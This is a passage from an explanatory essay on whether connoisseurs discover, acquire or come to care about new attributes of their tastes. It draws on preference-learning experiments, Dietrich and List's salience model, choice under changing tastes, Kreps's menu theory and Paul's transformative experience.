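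This means that settled habits are poor evidence of self-knowledge. Someone who has ordered the same espresso for 30 years may know exactly what she likes, or she may have stopped trying others in her first week. Three quarters of the players in the long games tried nothing new in the last five rounds, although many hadn't found all the fruits worth buying. In the final round they earned 95.4% of what they could have, but a player who bought only bread would have earned at least 81%, because no fruit was worth more than 80 points.

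One result fits badly with the formula for the value of trying C. Players with 20 rounds ahead of them had more to gain from experimenting right away than players with 10, but they tried fewer of the fruits on sale in the first round. They learned faster after that. The economists say they can't explain the slow start.

The computer fixed the players' values in advance, and the program had no rule that would let a player come to value a fruit more by eating a lot of it. So the game shows what people would do if their tastes were fixed, but it can't show that real tastes are fixed.

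### Learning about real music, beer and perfume

*Learning by consuming in the lab* (Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used real music instead, so that nobody had to assign the values. In each of 50 rounds, 140 people, mostly students, chose one of four styles, listened to a one-minute sample and rated it out of ten. Half of them chose among pop and rock, rap and R&B, classical, and jazz and blues. The others chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia, which few of them had heard before. To encourage careful choices and ratings, the experimenters gave everyone a recording of ten tracks picked with the help of their ratings.

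With music there is a complication that the fruit game avoided, which is satiation: people tire of what they hear repeatedly. The economists allow for it by writing the enjoyment of a sample as

enjoyment = taste + α/(1 + n)

where n is the number of samples of that style the person has heard, including this one, and α measures how quickly the novelty wears off. If α is 2, the first sample scores 1 point above the style's long-run level and the ninth only 0.2. Taste varies around a fixed average from one piece to another, and it is this average that the listener has to learn. Someone who leaves African music for European music may therefore have stable tastes and simply want a rest.

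People explored widely for about 12 rounds. After that, listeners with familiar styles settled down much more than those with unfamiliar styles, about half of whom went on choosing almost at random to the end. By the economists' estimate, people passed over the style they currently expected to enjoy most in 61.5% of unfamiliar choices and 44.7% of familiar ones. Exploring a lot early on raised average ratings slightly with familiar music (5.68 against 5.43) and made no difference with unfamiliar music, perhaps because the explorers spent more of their time on styles they turned out not to like.

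When the music was unfamiliar, the listeners began with roughly equal expectations of the four styles and ended up liking the Asian samples clearly less than the rest. This looks as if they had no preference at first and learned what they liked by listening. But the economists inferred the expectations from how often people said they had listened to each style before, without asking how much they expected to enjoy it. Someone who has never heard either of two styles may still expect to prefer one.

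Lévy-Garboua and colleagues also report that people's predictions moved closer to their true tastes. For African music, the average gap shrank from 2.28 points to 0.43. This is weaker support for discovery than it seems, because the predictions and the "true" tastes are both estimated from the same ratings, using a model that assumes a stable taste. A running average of someone's ratings will tend to approach their overall average whatever produced the ratings. Fifty minutes of music is also a short time for someone to acquire a taste.

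According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Steve Hoeffler, Dan Ariely, Pat West and Rod Duclos studied whether people learn more from depth of experience, meaning how much and how often they consume, or from breadth, meaning how many different products they have tried. They asked beer drinkers how many years they had been drinking, how many beers they had a week, and how many brands and types they knew, then gave them a blind tasting. Those with broader experience were better at picking out high-quality beers and at predicting which ones they would like. Breadth also helped people recognise their favourite brand of orange juice more than depth did, although the task seems to favour those who drink it most.

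The causation in the beer result could run the other way, because people who notice differences have more reason to try many beers. The perfume study deals with this better because the researchers assigned people scents from one family or from three, to smell once each or four times each. Breadth was again the better predictor of how well people learned their preferences. This fits the Bayesian picture, in which a drinker learns little from a tenth cup of the same coffee. It also fits Roberts's belief that comparing limoncellos side by side had changed his taste for them. But variety could equally train the nose, so the skill view can explain the result too.

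Variety doesn't help much if the attributes always come together. Suppose every aromatic coffee a drinker tries is also bitter. If she dislikes these coffees, she can't tell whether the aroma or the bitterness is the reason, and she may never order A, which she would love. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, study this problem for firms, platforms and governments that choose the bundles consumers experience. In their model, bundles built around popular goods slow learning, and bundles that break up the usual combinations speed it up. So even if tastes are fixed, whoever chooses the bundles can affect which tastes a person discovers.

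### Finding a taste or making one

The discovered preference hypothesis is hard to refute. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, point out that it seems to protect expected utility theory from unfavourable experiments. Whenever people's choices break the theory's axioms, a defender can say that those people needed more practice. Sugden recalls that in his own group's experiments the violations often persisted after people had repeated the tasks for real money. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence mixed and count the 2001 paper among those in which choices moved towards rational benchmarks with experience. These experiments mostly concern gambles, and a person could choose inconsistently between gambles and still have a fixed taste for aroma.

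The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to Plott's proposal to use rational preferences to explain mature choices and psychology to explain only the deviations. He compared this to studying optical illusions while taking accurate vision for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, and the same habit helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Similarly, whatever leads a novice to choose a flat coffee might also influence the connoisseur's choice of an aromatic one, so we shouldn't assume that the later choice reveals the true preference.

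Connoisseurs often feel that they have found out what they really like. In an email that Sugden reprints, Kahneman gives this sort of feeling some weight. People who imagined losing a theatre ticket often said they wouldn't buy another, but changed their minds when he asked whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People he asked about the cash first kept to their first answer, as if they recognised it as their own. With some other problems, people who saw that their answers conflicted had no idea which to keep. Sugden doubts that there is a "true self" to consult. A person whose taste had really changed might also feel that she had discovered a taste she already had.

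The main rival view is that experience creates preferences rather than revealing them. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked business students whether they would buy various products for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost all the students offered more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. Their valuations were consistent with one another, even though the overall level depended on an arbitrary number.

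A defender of discovery could reply that the students had never owned the keyboard. The same researchers addressed this objection in experiments with unpleasant noises. People heard a sample of the noise, considered a high or low payment for hearing it again, and then said how much they would need to be paid. The first figure they had considered still affected their demands after they had heard the noise several times. But these experiments show only that the amount of money people equate with an experience is arbitrary. The students didn't rank the two wines arbitrarily, so the results leave open whether a drinker's ranking of the four coffees could also start from an accident.

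James Cutting's work comes closer to this, because his subjects only had to say which of two pictures they liked better. He studied the "mere exposure" effect, a tendency to like things more just from encountering them more often. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure* (2003), he counted how often Impressionist paintings appeared in books in Cornell University's library. Students tended to prefer the painting that appeared more often, even though they recognised few of them. Publishers might just choose better paintings, so Cutting showed another class the rarer paintings several times during a lecture course, for a few seconds each and without comment. By the end of term, this class no longer preferred the paintings common in books.

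In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan, Margaret Moore and Matthew Kieran tested whether this would work with any painting. They showed students slides of paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a very popular American painter of glowing cottages whom critics disliked, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The more often students saw the Kinkades, the less they liked them. Their liking for the Millais paintings did not fall in the same way.

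So exposure alone doesn't always increase liking. The result fits discovery quite well, because a glance at a painting is weak evidence of how much one likes it, and further looks correct the first impression, upwards for some paintings and downwards for others. But the students may also have got better at seeing what was wrong with Kinkade's paintings, or they may have tired of them, as Hong's tasters may have tired of strong tea.

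A rise in liking after exposure doesn't show that exposure created the taste, either. The players in the fruit game underrated the fruits they hadn't tried. Being forced to try them would have raised the players' opinion of those fruits on average, without changing their tastes.

We could distinguish discovering a taste from forming one by testing whether extra exposure still has an effect once people have nothing left to learn. Suppose we randomly assign drinkers to two groups and let both taste coffees A, B, C and D until their expectations match their ratings. One group then drinks C every day for a year while the other drinks B. After a break long enough for any boredom to pass, both groups rank the four coffees blind. If experience only reveals tastes, the two groups should rank them alike on average, because they had nothing left to learn from the extra cups. If the C drinkers rank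 C higher than the B drinkers do, the year of drinking it changed either their taste or their skill at enjoying it. Cutting and Meskin's group each controlled what their students saw, as this test requires, but the students got only a few glances in a lecture, so they may still have been finding out what they liked.

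## The view that new attributes start to count

Lancaster (1976), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, a reprint of a 1966 article, set out the idea McCain used, that people want the characteristics of goods and not the goods themselves. He assumed that each good has several characteristics in fixed proportions. A shop, for example, can't sell aroma by itself, only coffees that have more or less of it. This approach suggests another explanation of the connoisseur effect. Perhaps a characteristic the drinker used to ignore starts to count, though her skill stays the same and she has no hidden taste to discover.

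*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) turned this idea into a general model of how preferences form and change. A related paper, *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011), includes wine among its examples. An ordinary drinker may care only whether a wine is red or white, sweet or dry, cheap or expensive. She may know something about its acidity and oak without caring about either. If they begin to matter to her, her preferences can change even though she has learned nothing new about the wine. This would also explain how the coffee drinker, who could always tell A from B, came to care which she got.

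### A fixed ranking of bundles

The model has a set of options (the four coffees) and a set of attributes that each option either has or lacks (mildness and aroma). At any time only some attributes are salient, meaning that they affect the person's ranking. The set of salient attributes, M, is {mild} for the novice and {mild, aromatic} for the connoisseur. Dietrich and List call M a "motivational state", but for someone gaining experience we can think of it as a stage. At each possible stage the person has a complete and transitive ranking of the options.

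A bundle is a set of attributes, and M(x) is the bundle of salient attributes that option x has. The last part of the model is the weighing relation, a ranking of bundles that stays the same at every stage. Writing ≿ for "at least as good as" between options, and ≥ for the same thing between bundles, the rule is:

x ≿ y at stage M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y)

| Coffee | Bundle when only mildness is salient | Bundle when both attributes are salient |
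|---|---|---|
| A | {mild} | {mild, aromatic} |
| B | {mild} | {mild} |
| C | {} | {aromatic} |
| D | {} | {} |

Suppose the drinker's weighing relation is {mild, aromatic} > {aromatic} > {mild} > {}. When only mildness is salient, A and B tie for first and C and D tie for last, as they did for the novice. When both attributes are salient, the ranking is A, C, B, D, as it was for the connoisseur. Under the same relation, A and C tie above B and D when only aroma is salient, and all four coffees tie when neither attribute is.

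Her preference between B and C reverses, but the underlying weighing relation ranked {aromatic} above {mild} all along. As a novice, she never had to compare those two bundles, because aroma didn't count for her and C's bundle was empty. The model also covers a drinker who turns out to dislike aroma, without giving her a negative skill. Her weighing relation could be {mild} > {} > {mild, aromatic} > {aromatic}, which yields the ranking B, D, A, C once both attributes are salient.

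The model doesn't explain why an attribute becomes salient, which is a question for psychologists. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, sketch three possibilities. A novice might not have the concept of aroma as something separate from strength. She might have the concept but not grasp what a good aroma is like. Or she might grasp that too but not pay attention to it when she chooses. Attributes can also stop being salient, as when someone who has had gallstones no longer cares whether food tastes rich.

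### The two axioms

Dietrich and List derive the weighing relation from two axioms about how a person's rankings at different stages fit together.

- Axiom 1: if two options have the same salient attributes, the person is indifferent between them. In symbols, if M(x) = M(y), then x ~ y at M, where ~ means indifference.
- Axiom 2: if more attributes become salient but neither of two options has any of the new ones, the person's preference between those two options stays the same. In symbols, if M ⊆ M′ and neither x nor y has any attribute that is in M′ but not in M, then x ≿ y at M if and only if x ≿ y at M′.

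They prove that the rankings satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates them all. The proof requires that if two stages are possible, the stage at which only their shared attributes are salient is also possible. A drinker who only adds attributes always meets this condition, because the attributes shared by an earlier and a later stage are just those salient at the earlier one.

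The main step is to show that the person ranks two bundles, S and T, the same way at every stage where they occur. Suppose x and y have the bundles S and T at one stage, and x′ and y′ have the same two bundles at another. Everything in S and T is salient at both stages, so x, y, x′ and y′ all keep their bundles at the stage where only the attributes salient at both are salient. By Axiom 2, the ranking of x against y is the same there as at the first stage, and the ranking of x′ against y′ is the same there as at the second. By Axiom 1, x ties with x′ and y ties with y′ there, so the person ranks x against y at the first stage just as she ranks x′ against y′ at the second.

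### What noticing aroma can't change

B and D both lack aroma. By Axiom 2, a drinker who preferred B to D must still prefer B after she starts to notice aroma. There are 24 ways to rank four coffees without ties, and the model allows the 12 that put B above D. In some of these, the attributes clash. For example, a drinker might enjoy aroma in a mild coffee but dislike it in a bitter one, which would give the ranking A, B, D, C.

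Dietrich and List also consider a stronger version of Axiom 2, under which a new attribute doesn't change the preference between two options if both have it or both lack it. A and C are both aromatic, so the novice would also have to keep preferring A to C. If any set of attributes can be salient, the stronger version allows only four strict rankings: A, B, C, D; A, C, B, D; B, A, D, C; and B, D, A, C. A drinker who is finding out whether she likes aroma can reach the same four, so we can't tell from her final ranking whether she discovered a taste or began to care about a new attribute. Dietrich and List generally defend only the weaker version, because they don't want to rule out interactions between attributes.

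In the simplest case, where attributes don't interact, each has a fixed weight and the drinker adds up the weights of the salient ones. With weights of 1 for mildness and 2 for aroma, the connoisseur has the same utilities as on the skill view. The skill view takes her there through the pure refinement A, B, C, D, but here she can jump straight from the novice's ranking because an attribute either counts or doesn't. The sudden turning points that Alan and Suzy described seem to fit the jump better, though this is weak evidence because people may remember a slow change as a sudden one. A drinker could also change slowly on the attribute view, if floral, fruity and smoky aromas became salient one at a time.

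Acquired tastes are harder for this view to explain. Suppose a drinker comes to like bitterness itself and now prefers D to B. Noticing aroma can't explain this, so she must have started to care about some further attribute that one of the two coffees has and the other lacks. If D is full-bodied and B is thin, that attribute could be body. Her weighing relation could put {full-bodied} above {mild}, and she would then prefer D to B as soon as body became salient.

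On this explanation, though, she likes body and accepts bitterness to get it, but still doesn't like bitterness itself. We could check by offering her a mild coffee and a bitter one, both without aroma or body. By Axiom 2, she should still choose the mild one, as she did when she was a novice.

### Can we always find another attribute?

If she chooses the bitter one, we could look for yet another attribute. Dietrich and List do something similar with a possible counterexample of their own. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. Then he starts to care whether a dinner comes with Bordeaux, his attitude to food becomes more sophisticated, and he prefers the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so he seems to violate Axiom 2. They reply that the description of the case leaves out an attribute, the sophistication of the food, which has become salient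 along with the wine. The vegan restaurant has this attribute.

The reply is plausible here, since people who get interested in wine may well become choosier about food. But if we can add attributes whenever we need them, Axiom 2 rules out nothing. We could explain the taste for D by listing "bitter" as an attribute alongside "mild" and supposing bitterness has just become salient. We could even invent new attributes for every stage, with each attribute belonging to only one coffee. No bundle would then appear at more than one stage, and for any history of preferences, some weighing relation would fit.

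Dietrich and List expected the objection that their model can explain anything. They answer that the model yields definite predictions once we add hypotheses about which sets of attributes can be salient together, which observable circumstances make which attributes salient, and what the weighing relation is. If a prediction fails, either the model or one of the added hypotheses could be wrong, but they point out that other scientists face the same problem.

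Even one of these hypotheses can be enough. If at most three attributes can be salient at once, there are at most 2³ = 8 bundles at any stage, so nobody could sort coffees into more than eight ranks. Ranking the roughly 140 sakes at Roberts's tasting without ties would require at least eight yes-or-no attributes, because seven give only 128 bundles.

So some versions of the model could turn out to be false. But we can't test the model well on a particular drinker unless we settle on her attributes before we see her rankings. In their 2011 paper, Dietrich and List allow two readings of a similar pair of axioms. We can treat them as testable claims about psychology, or as rules for describing a person's attributes correctly. On the second reading, if a drinker reverses her ranking of B and D after noticing aroma, we learn only that we listed the wrong attributes, and no ranking could count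 against the axioms.

That paper also replaces yes-or-no attributes with dimensions, which makes one of these escapes harder. "Mild" and "bitter" are now two ends of a single dimension, and if the drinker always cared about it, bitterness can't become newly salient. When at least three dimensions can affect her preferences, and those preferences are continuous, the axioms imply that her utility is a sum with one term for each salient dimension:

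u(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + …

Here x₁ is the coffee's position on the first dimension, such as how bitter it is, and v₁ gives the value she places on that position. The functions v₁, v₂ and so on never change, so the model doesn't fit someone whose favourite level of bitterness rises over the years, unless a newly salient dimension accounts for the rise.

A fair test would specify the attributes in advance. We could teach one group of novices to attend only to aroma, leave a second group alone, and have both rank B and D blind before and after the lesson. Some people in each group will reverse their ranking for no particular reason. But if reversals are clearly more common among those who had the lesson, either Axiom 2 is wrong or the lesson made something besides aroma salient. Tasting notes from both groups would help us decide which.

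A model can also predict the right choice from the wrong attribute. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one, we could predict her choice just as well by supposing that only the cup's colour is salient. Swapping the cups would expose the mistake. Schwarz's deeper worry is that Dietrich and List don't give an informative account of what makes an attribute salient. If we define a salient attribute as one that is a reason for the person's preference, it isn't clear what attention has to do with salience.

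### One utility function for every stage

No single utility function over the four coffees fits both the novice and the connoisseur, but a single function over bundles of salient attributes does. Let V be 3 for {mild, aromatic}, 2 for {aromatic}, 1 for {mild} and 0 for {}. Scoring each coffee by the attributes salient to the drinker then reproduces the novice's and the connoisseur's separate utility functions.

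This doesn't always work, because a weighing relation can go round in a circle even if the person's ranking of the options is transitive at every stage. Dietrich and List give an example with three cars. A Monster Hummer is fast and big, a Sports Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and a Family Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. Suppose a buyer has these preferences:

- When speed and size are salient, she prefers the Beetle, which is only fast, to the Hybrid, which is only big.
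- When size and the environment are salient, she prefers the Hummer, which is only big, to the Beetle, which is only friendly.
- When speed and the environment are salient, she prefers the Hybrid, which is only friendly, to the Hummer, which is only fast.

Her weighing relation then contains the cycle {fast} > {big} > {friendly} > {fast}, so no utility function over bundles can represent it. She can still rank the cars transitively at each stage, because every car has two of the three attributes. So she never has to rank all three single attributes against one another at any stage.

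A remark by Dietrich and List leads to a condition that rules out such circles. They note that a weighing relation gives a complete and transitive ranking of the options at a stage exactly when it is complete and transitive over the bundles that options have at that stage. Suppose that a stage is possible at which every attribute is salient, and that for every bundle there is an option with those attributes and no others. At this fully attentive stage, every bundle belongs to some option. It follows, although Dietrich and List don't put it this way, that the weighing relation must be complete and transitive over all the bundles. With finitely many attributes there are finitely many bundles, so we can build V by counting how many bundles rank below each one. The utility of option x at any stage M is then:

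u(x) = V(M(x))

In their 2013 paper, Dietrich and List prove a more general result directly from the axioms. No single stage has to include every attribute, as long as any two possible stages fit inside a larger possible one. There must still be an option for every bundle. In the car example, this means adding a car that is only fast, one that is only big, one that is only environmentally friendly, and one that is none of these, for which they suggest an East German Trabant.

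It must be possible to reach the fully attentive stage, though nobody has to reach it. The four coffees meet both conditions, since there is a coffee for each bundle and the connoisseur cares about both attributes. Real coffees may not meet them, because a taster may be unable to keep 20 attributes in mind at once, and some attributes may never occur alone. For example, if every aromatic coffee were also full-bodied, no coffee would have the bundle {aromatic}.

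When the conditions do hold, we can work out the novice's ranking from that of a fully attentive connoisseur, but not the reverse. We can read off the whole weighing relation from the connoisseur's ranking (A, C, B, D). We can then predict that if aroma stopped counting for her, perhaps because she had a cold, A would tie with B and C with D. From the novice's ranking we learn only that {mild} is above {}, so we can't tell whether she will come to love aroma or hate it.

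Dietrich and List show that the same kind of condition yields a stronger result for gambles. If the person ranks gambles by expected utility at every stage, and versions of the two axioms hold for gambles, then one function over bundles supplies the utilities for all stages, with a common zero and unit. The novice's 1 for coffee A and the connoisseur's 3 would then be on the same scale. For someone who cares about both attributes, the step from {mild} to {mild, aromatic} would be twice as large as the step from {} to {mild}. But these numbers still describe how one person weighs bundles, so we can't use them to tell whether the connoisseur enjoys A more than the novice did.

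### What the model adds to multi-attribute utility theory

Schwarz describes the model as a "rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory, with an added element of flexibility". Multi-attribute utility theory is a standard tool in decision analysis, the applied branch of decision theory. An analyst describes each option by a list of its attributes and assigns utilities to the lists. An analyst comparing flats, for instance, might list each flat's rent, size and distance from work. The function V likewise assigns utilities to lists of coffees' attributes.

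The standard tool uses the same attributes in every situation, while in Dietrich and List's model, which attributes count depends on the situation. Schwarz likes the general approach but isn't entirely convinced that the added flexibility explains what they want it to. For example, they want to explain framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Schwarz argues that the model would then have to treat two descriptions of the same feature as different attributes, so an outcome might no longer determine its list of attributes.

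The flexibility is more useful for connoisseurs, because with a fixed list and a fixed utility for each list, the novice and the connoisseur would have to rank the coffees alike. An analyst could avoid this by letting the weights change, so that aroma counts for 0 at first and 2 later. But if weights can change freely, the weight of mildness could also go from 1 to −1, and then B and D would swap places. In the additive case, Dietrich and List's model only lets weights switch on and off. It is therefore more flexible than multi-attribute utility theory with fixed weights and more restrictive than a version that allows any weights. This restriction makes it possible to predict one stage from another.

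### Has the drinker's taste changed?

Dietrich and List offer two descriptions of what happens when an attribute becomes salient. The first treats the options as the coffees themselves, and the drinker's preferences among them change. The second treats the options as the coffees as she perceives them, and her preferences among those never change. For example, someone who perceives a café latte and an Australian flat white as the same thing will be indifferent between them, and may come to prefer one after learning to see them as different. Dietrich and List think the choice between the descriptions is partly "in the eye of the beholder", and that psychologists may have to settle it. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) refers to the salient properties that a person "most prefers", which suggests that they were by then comfortable treating the weighing relation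 as a kind of preference.

The second description is close to Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are stable, with changes in perception taking the place of changes in skill. The model is harder to recast as one in which the drinker simply gains information. To learn by Bayes' rule that she likes aroma, she must already have given that possibility some probability, so it must have occurred to her before. This kind of learning also tends to go in one direction, since evidence rules possibilities out, yet someone might care about aroma every Sunday and only about caffeine every Monday. A defender of the discovery view could reply that her circumstances differ between the two days, and that she has always liked aroma when she has time to enjoy it. Dietrich and List object that distinguishing options finely enough to handle every such case requires crediting people with beliefs and preferences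 about an implausibly large number of options.

Dietrich and List's model has trouble with a drinker who keeps caring about the same attributes but changes how much each matters to her. Suppose she cares about mildness and aroma at both 30 and 50, but ranks the coffees A, B, C, D at 30 and A, C, B, D at 50. Her weighing relation would have to put {mild} above {aromatic} at 30 and below it at 50, so it can't stay the same. The simplest explanation is that she has come to weigh the old attributes differently, though we could again look for a new attribute that C has and B lacks. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change a person's weighing relation. If deliberation or 20 years of drinking coffee can change it, then shifts of attention don't explain every change in taste.

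## The view that tastes really change, and how to choose when they will

A drinker who weighs aroma against mildness differently at 50 than at 30 may have changed her taste. On this view, the novice and the connoisseur have different utility functions, and no constant taste underlies them. The novice's 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the connoisseur's 3, 1, 2 and 0 were each right for her at the time.

The view that tastes really change is hard to fault as a description, partly because it fits any history. But it creates a difficulty when someone has to make a choice that will affect her taste. Under expected utility theory, people should choose by their beliefs and their utility function, but she will have two utility functions. Suppose a coffee shop offers her a year-long tasting course. If tastes were constant, as Stigler and Becker think, she could use one function to compare her life with the course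 and her life without it. If tastes change, she has to decide whether to use her current function or the one she would have after the course.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes a novelist with a similar problem. Cheragh has had a novel in mind for five years. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards, and the finished book would fall short of the new ones. Whether or not she writes it, she'll wish she had made the other choice.

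Some changes of taste are much easier to plan for. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can pay £50 into his pension scheme now for a trip to a high-octane theme park when he is 90. He'd love the trip today but probably won't then, so it seems silly to pay. Fernando can bind his pension scheme to give 10% of his pension payments to charity after he retires, though he expects by then to want his children to have the money. It's much less obvious that he should defer to his later preference, because he thinks the charities should have the money whatever he later wants.

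Preferences about what to drink are usually like Erik's. A novice buying beans for next year who expects to be a connoisseur by then should buy the ones she'll like next year. But her preference about whether to become a connoisseur may be more like Fernando's. She might think that fussing over coffee is a waste of a morning, including her future mornings.

### Paying twice to keep the same coffee

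Ignoring a coming change of taste can cost money. Suppose the novice has a bag of C, the bitter and aromatic coffee, which she'll open in a month. For 50 cents, the shop offers to exchange it for B, the mild and flat one. She prefers B, so she pays. Then she takes a tasting course, comes to prefer C, and pays another 50 cents to change back. She ends up with the bag she started with and a dollar less, which is worse than never trading by both the novice's ranking and the connoisseur's.

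Her preferences were complete and transitive at each stage, but she lost out because she used her ranking at the time to pick a coffee she would drink after her taste had changed. If she had drunk B before the course, she would have got something she liked for her 50 cents. She may also have been unable to foresee the change, in which case it would be harsh to call her irrational. Pettigrew argues more generally that being open to exploitation doesn't make a person irrational.

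If she does foresee the change, she can respond in several ways. Assume that the novice would pay more than 50 cents to have B instead of C, and the connoisseur more than 50 cents to have C instead of B. Three outcomes are possible, and the two rank them differently:

- Novice, from best to worst: B for 50 cents, C for nothing, C for a dollar.
- Connoisseur, from best to worst: C for nothing, C for a dollar, B for 50 cents.

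| Way of choosing | What she does | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | swaps, planning to keep B, then swaps back | C, a dollar poorer |
| Sophisticated | refuses the first swap | C, nothing spent |
| Resolute | swaps and keeps B | B, 50 cents poorer |

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and doesn't ask whether she will carry it out. The economist Robert Strotz, who studied such people in the 1950s, thought someone who sees the problem could either bind herself in advance or choose the best plan among those she will follow. In the 1970s Peter Hammond, another economist, developed the contrast between naive and sophisticated choice with the case of a potential addict, who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but will prefer to go on once he has tried it. If he is naive, he tries it and becomes an addict, and if he is sophisticated, he never starts.

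The sophisticated novice reasons in the same way. She knows that if she takes B she'll later pay a dollar to get C back, so her real choice is between C for nothing and C for a dollar. So she keeps her bag of C and does better than the naive novice by both rankings.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different policy, resolute choice, in which a person makes a plan and sticks to it even if she later ranks another option higher. The resolute novice takes B and keeps it after the course, although by then she would rather pay another 50 cents for C. Resolve makes sense when the later preference is a passing temptation and the person will be glad afterwards that she resisted it. Here the preference for C is lasting, so she would keep drinking coffee she now finds flat to follow a plan based on her old taste. Resolve gets her a better result than sophistication by the novice's ranking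 and a worse one by the connoisseur's, so the choice between the two policies again depends on whose ranking counts.

A sophisticated novice might follow Strotz's idea of binding oneself and look for a shop that refuses exchanges, so that she could buy B and be sure of keeping it. She would then be paying to have fewer options later, whereas many people facing a change of taste would pay to keep their options open.

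### Keeping both coffees on the menu

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied how a person ranks menus, which are sets of options from which she will later choose one. Suppose the drinker has to pick a café for next year's breakfasts without knowing whether the tasting course will change what she likes. One café serves only B, another only C, and a third both. She may prefer the third to each of the others.

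A single fixed utility function over coffees can't explain this. If she knew what she would want, a menu would be worth as much as its best coffee. Adding C to a menu with only B would help only if C were better than B, and then C alone would be as good as both.

Kreps showed what her ranking of menus must be like if we are to explain it by uncertainty about her future taste. With finitely many options, and a complete and transitive ranking of menus, two axioms are enough:

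- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
- If adding some options to a menu makes no difference, then adding them still makes no difference after the menu has grown in other ways.

The second axiom is easiest to see with D, which is bitter and flat. If adding D to a menu with only B on it is worth nothing to her, she must expect never to prefer D to B. Adding D to a menu of B and C should then also be worth nothing, because she can still choose B.

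Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a set of possible later utility functions, u₁, u₂ and so on, such that a higher total always goes with the preferred menu:

V(menu) = (highest u₁ on the menu) + (highest u₂ on the menu) + …

For example, suppose she gives the course an even chance of working. If it fails, B will be worth 1 to her and C nothing. If it works, B will be worth 1 and C will be worth 2. We can build the probabilities into the total by halving each utility. The menus are then worth:

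- B only: ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1
- C only: ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1
- B and C: ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5

So a utility function can represent someone who expects her taste to change, if it is defined over menus instead of coffees. But the theorem shows only that she chooses as if she were uncertain about her future taste. Someone with a fixed taste that she hasn't discovered yet would value the larger menu for the same reason, with u₁ and u₂ as her two guesses about it. We therefore can't tell from her choice of café whether her taste will change or she will discover the taste she already has.

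We also can't tell how likely she thinks the change is. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard representations of this kind can't separate a person's possible tastes from her beliefs about which she will have. Suppose the drinker gives the course a three-quarters chance of working. If it fails, B will be worth 2 and C nothing, and if it works, B will be worth ⅔ and C 4/3. The three menus are again worth 1, 1 and 1.5. Sadowski addresses this by letting the person's choice between menus also depend on outside circumstances that we can observe.

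We can also learn more by watching what she orders. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver note that most work after Kreps concentrated on the choice of menu and left the later choice from it implicit. Their diner picks a restaurant that serves both salad and steak because she doesn't know which she'll want. We can learn more about how uncertain she was from what she then eats. A drinker who pays extra for the café with both coffees and orders B every morning for a year may have overestimated her chance of becoming a connoisseur.

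Kreps's first axiom also treats whatever the connoisseur later prefers as a gain, so an extra option never hurts. The novice who wanted a shop without exchanges breaks this axiom, because she'd rather have B alone than B with the option of going back to C. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the theory to people who sometimes prefer commitment. It also shows that the set of possible later preferences is essentially unique when people rank a richer set of menus.

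Dekel and colleagues take up Kreps's later suggestion that his model could cover contingencies a person doesn't foresee. A novice who couldn't list the ways her taste might develop may still want to keep her options open, and we could work out a set of later tastes from her choices. That would help an economist studying her, but it would be much less help to her in deciding whether to take the course, since she would need to know what those tastes are before she could use them.

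### Deciding about an experience one can't imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks people often lack this knowledge when it matters most. In a talk, *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines someone at breakfast in Thailand who must choose between ripe pineapple, which she likes, and durian, which she has never tasted. Descriptions of durian range from ambrosia to vanilla ice cream eaten beside a sewer. Even chefs disagree about it, so a sophisticated palate wouldn't tell her whether she will like it. Paul holds that a person can't know what durian tastes like until she tries it. In that sense its utility for her is "not defined", and she can't choose by asking which taste she prefers.

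Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it. An experience is personally transformative if it also changes what the person cares about in important ways. Paul's main examples of experiences that do both are having a first child and, for someone who has always been deaf, getting a cochlear implant. Flipping a coin to choose breakfast does no harm, nor does trying durian for the sake of discovery. But Paul thinks we want to decide rationally whether to have a child, and we lack the utilities needed for the calculation.

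A cup of aromatic coffee is like the durian in that a curious novice can just try it. Long training is a little closer to Paul's bigger cases, because the novice may not be able to imagine what an expert tastes, and the training may change what she spends money on and what she can still enjoy, as the sake tasting did for Roberts. But very few people change as much by learning about coffee as by becoming parents, so the coffee drinker's choice has the same structure as Paul's problem, with much less at stake.

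Pettigrew thinks that ordinary decision theory can handle the part of the problem that comes from ignorance. In a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, he considers whether to try Vegemite, which he has never eaten. The drinker who didn't know whether she liked aroma could at least list the two possibilities. Someone facing a wholly new taste may be unable to list the possible tastes at all. Pettigrew's answer is that she can still give probabilities to the possible utilities:

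value of trying it = sum of (u × probability that its utility for me is u)

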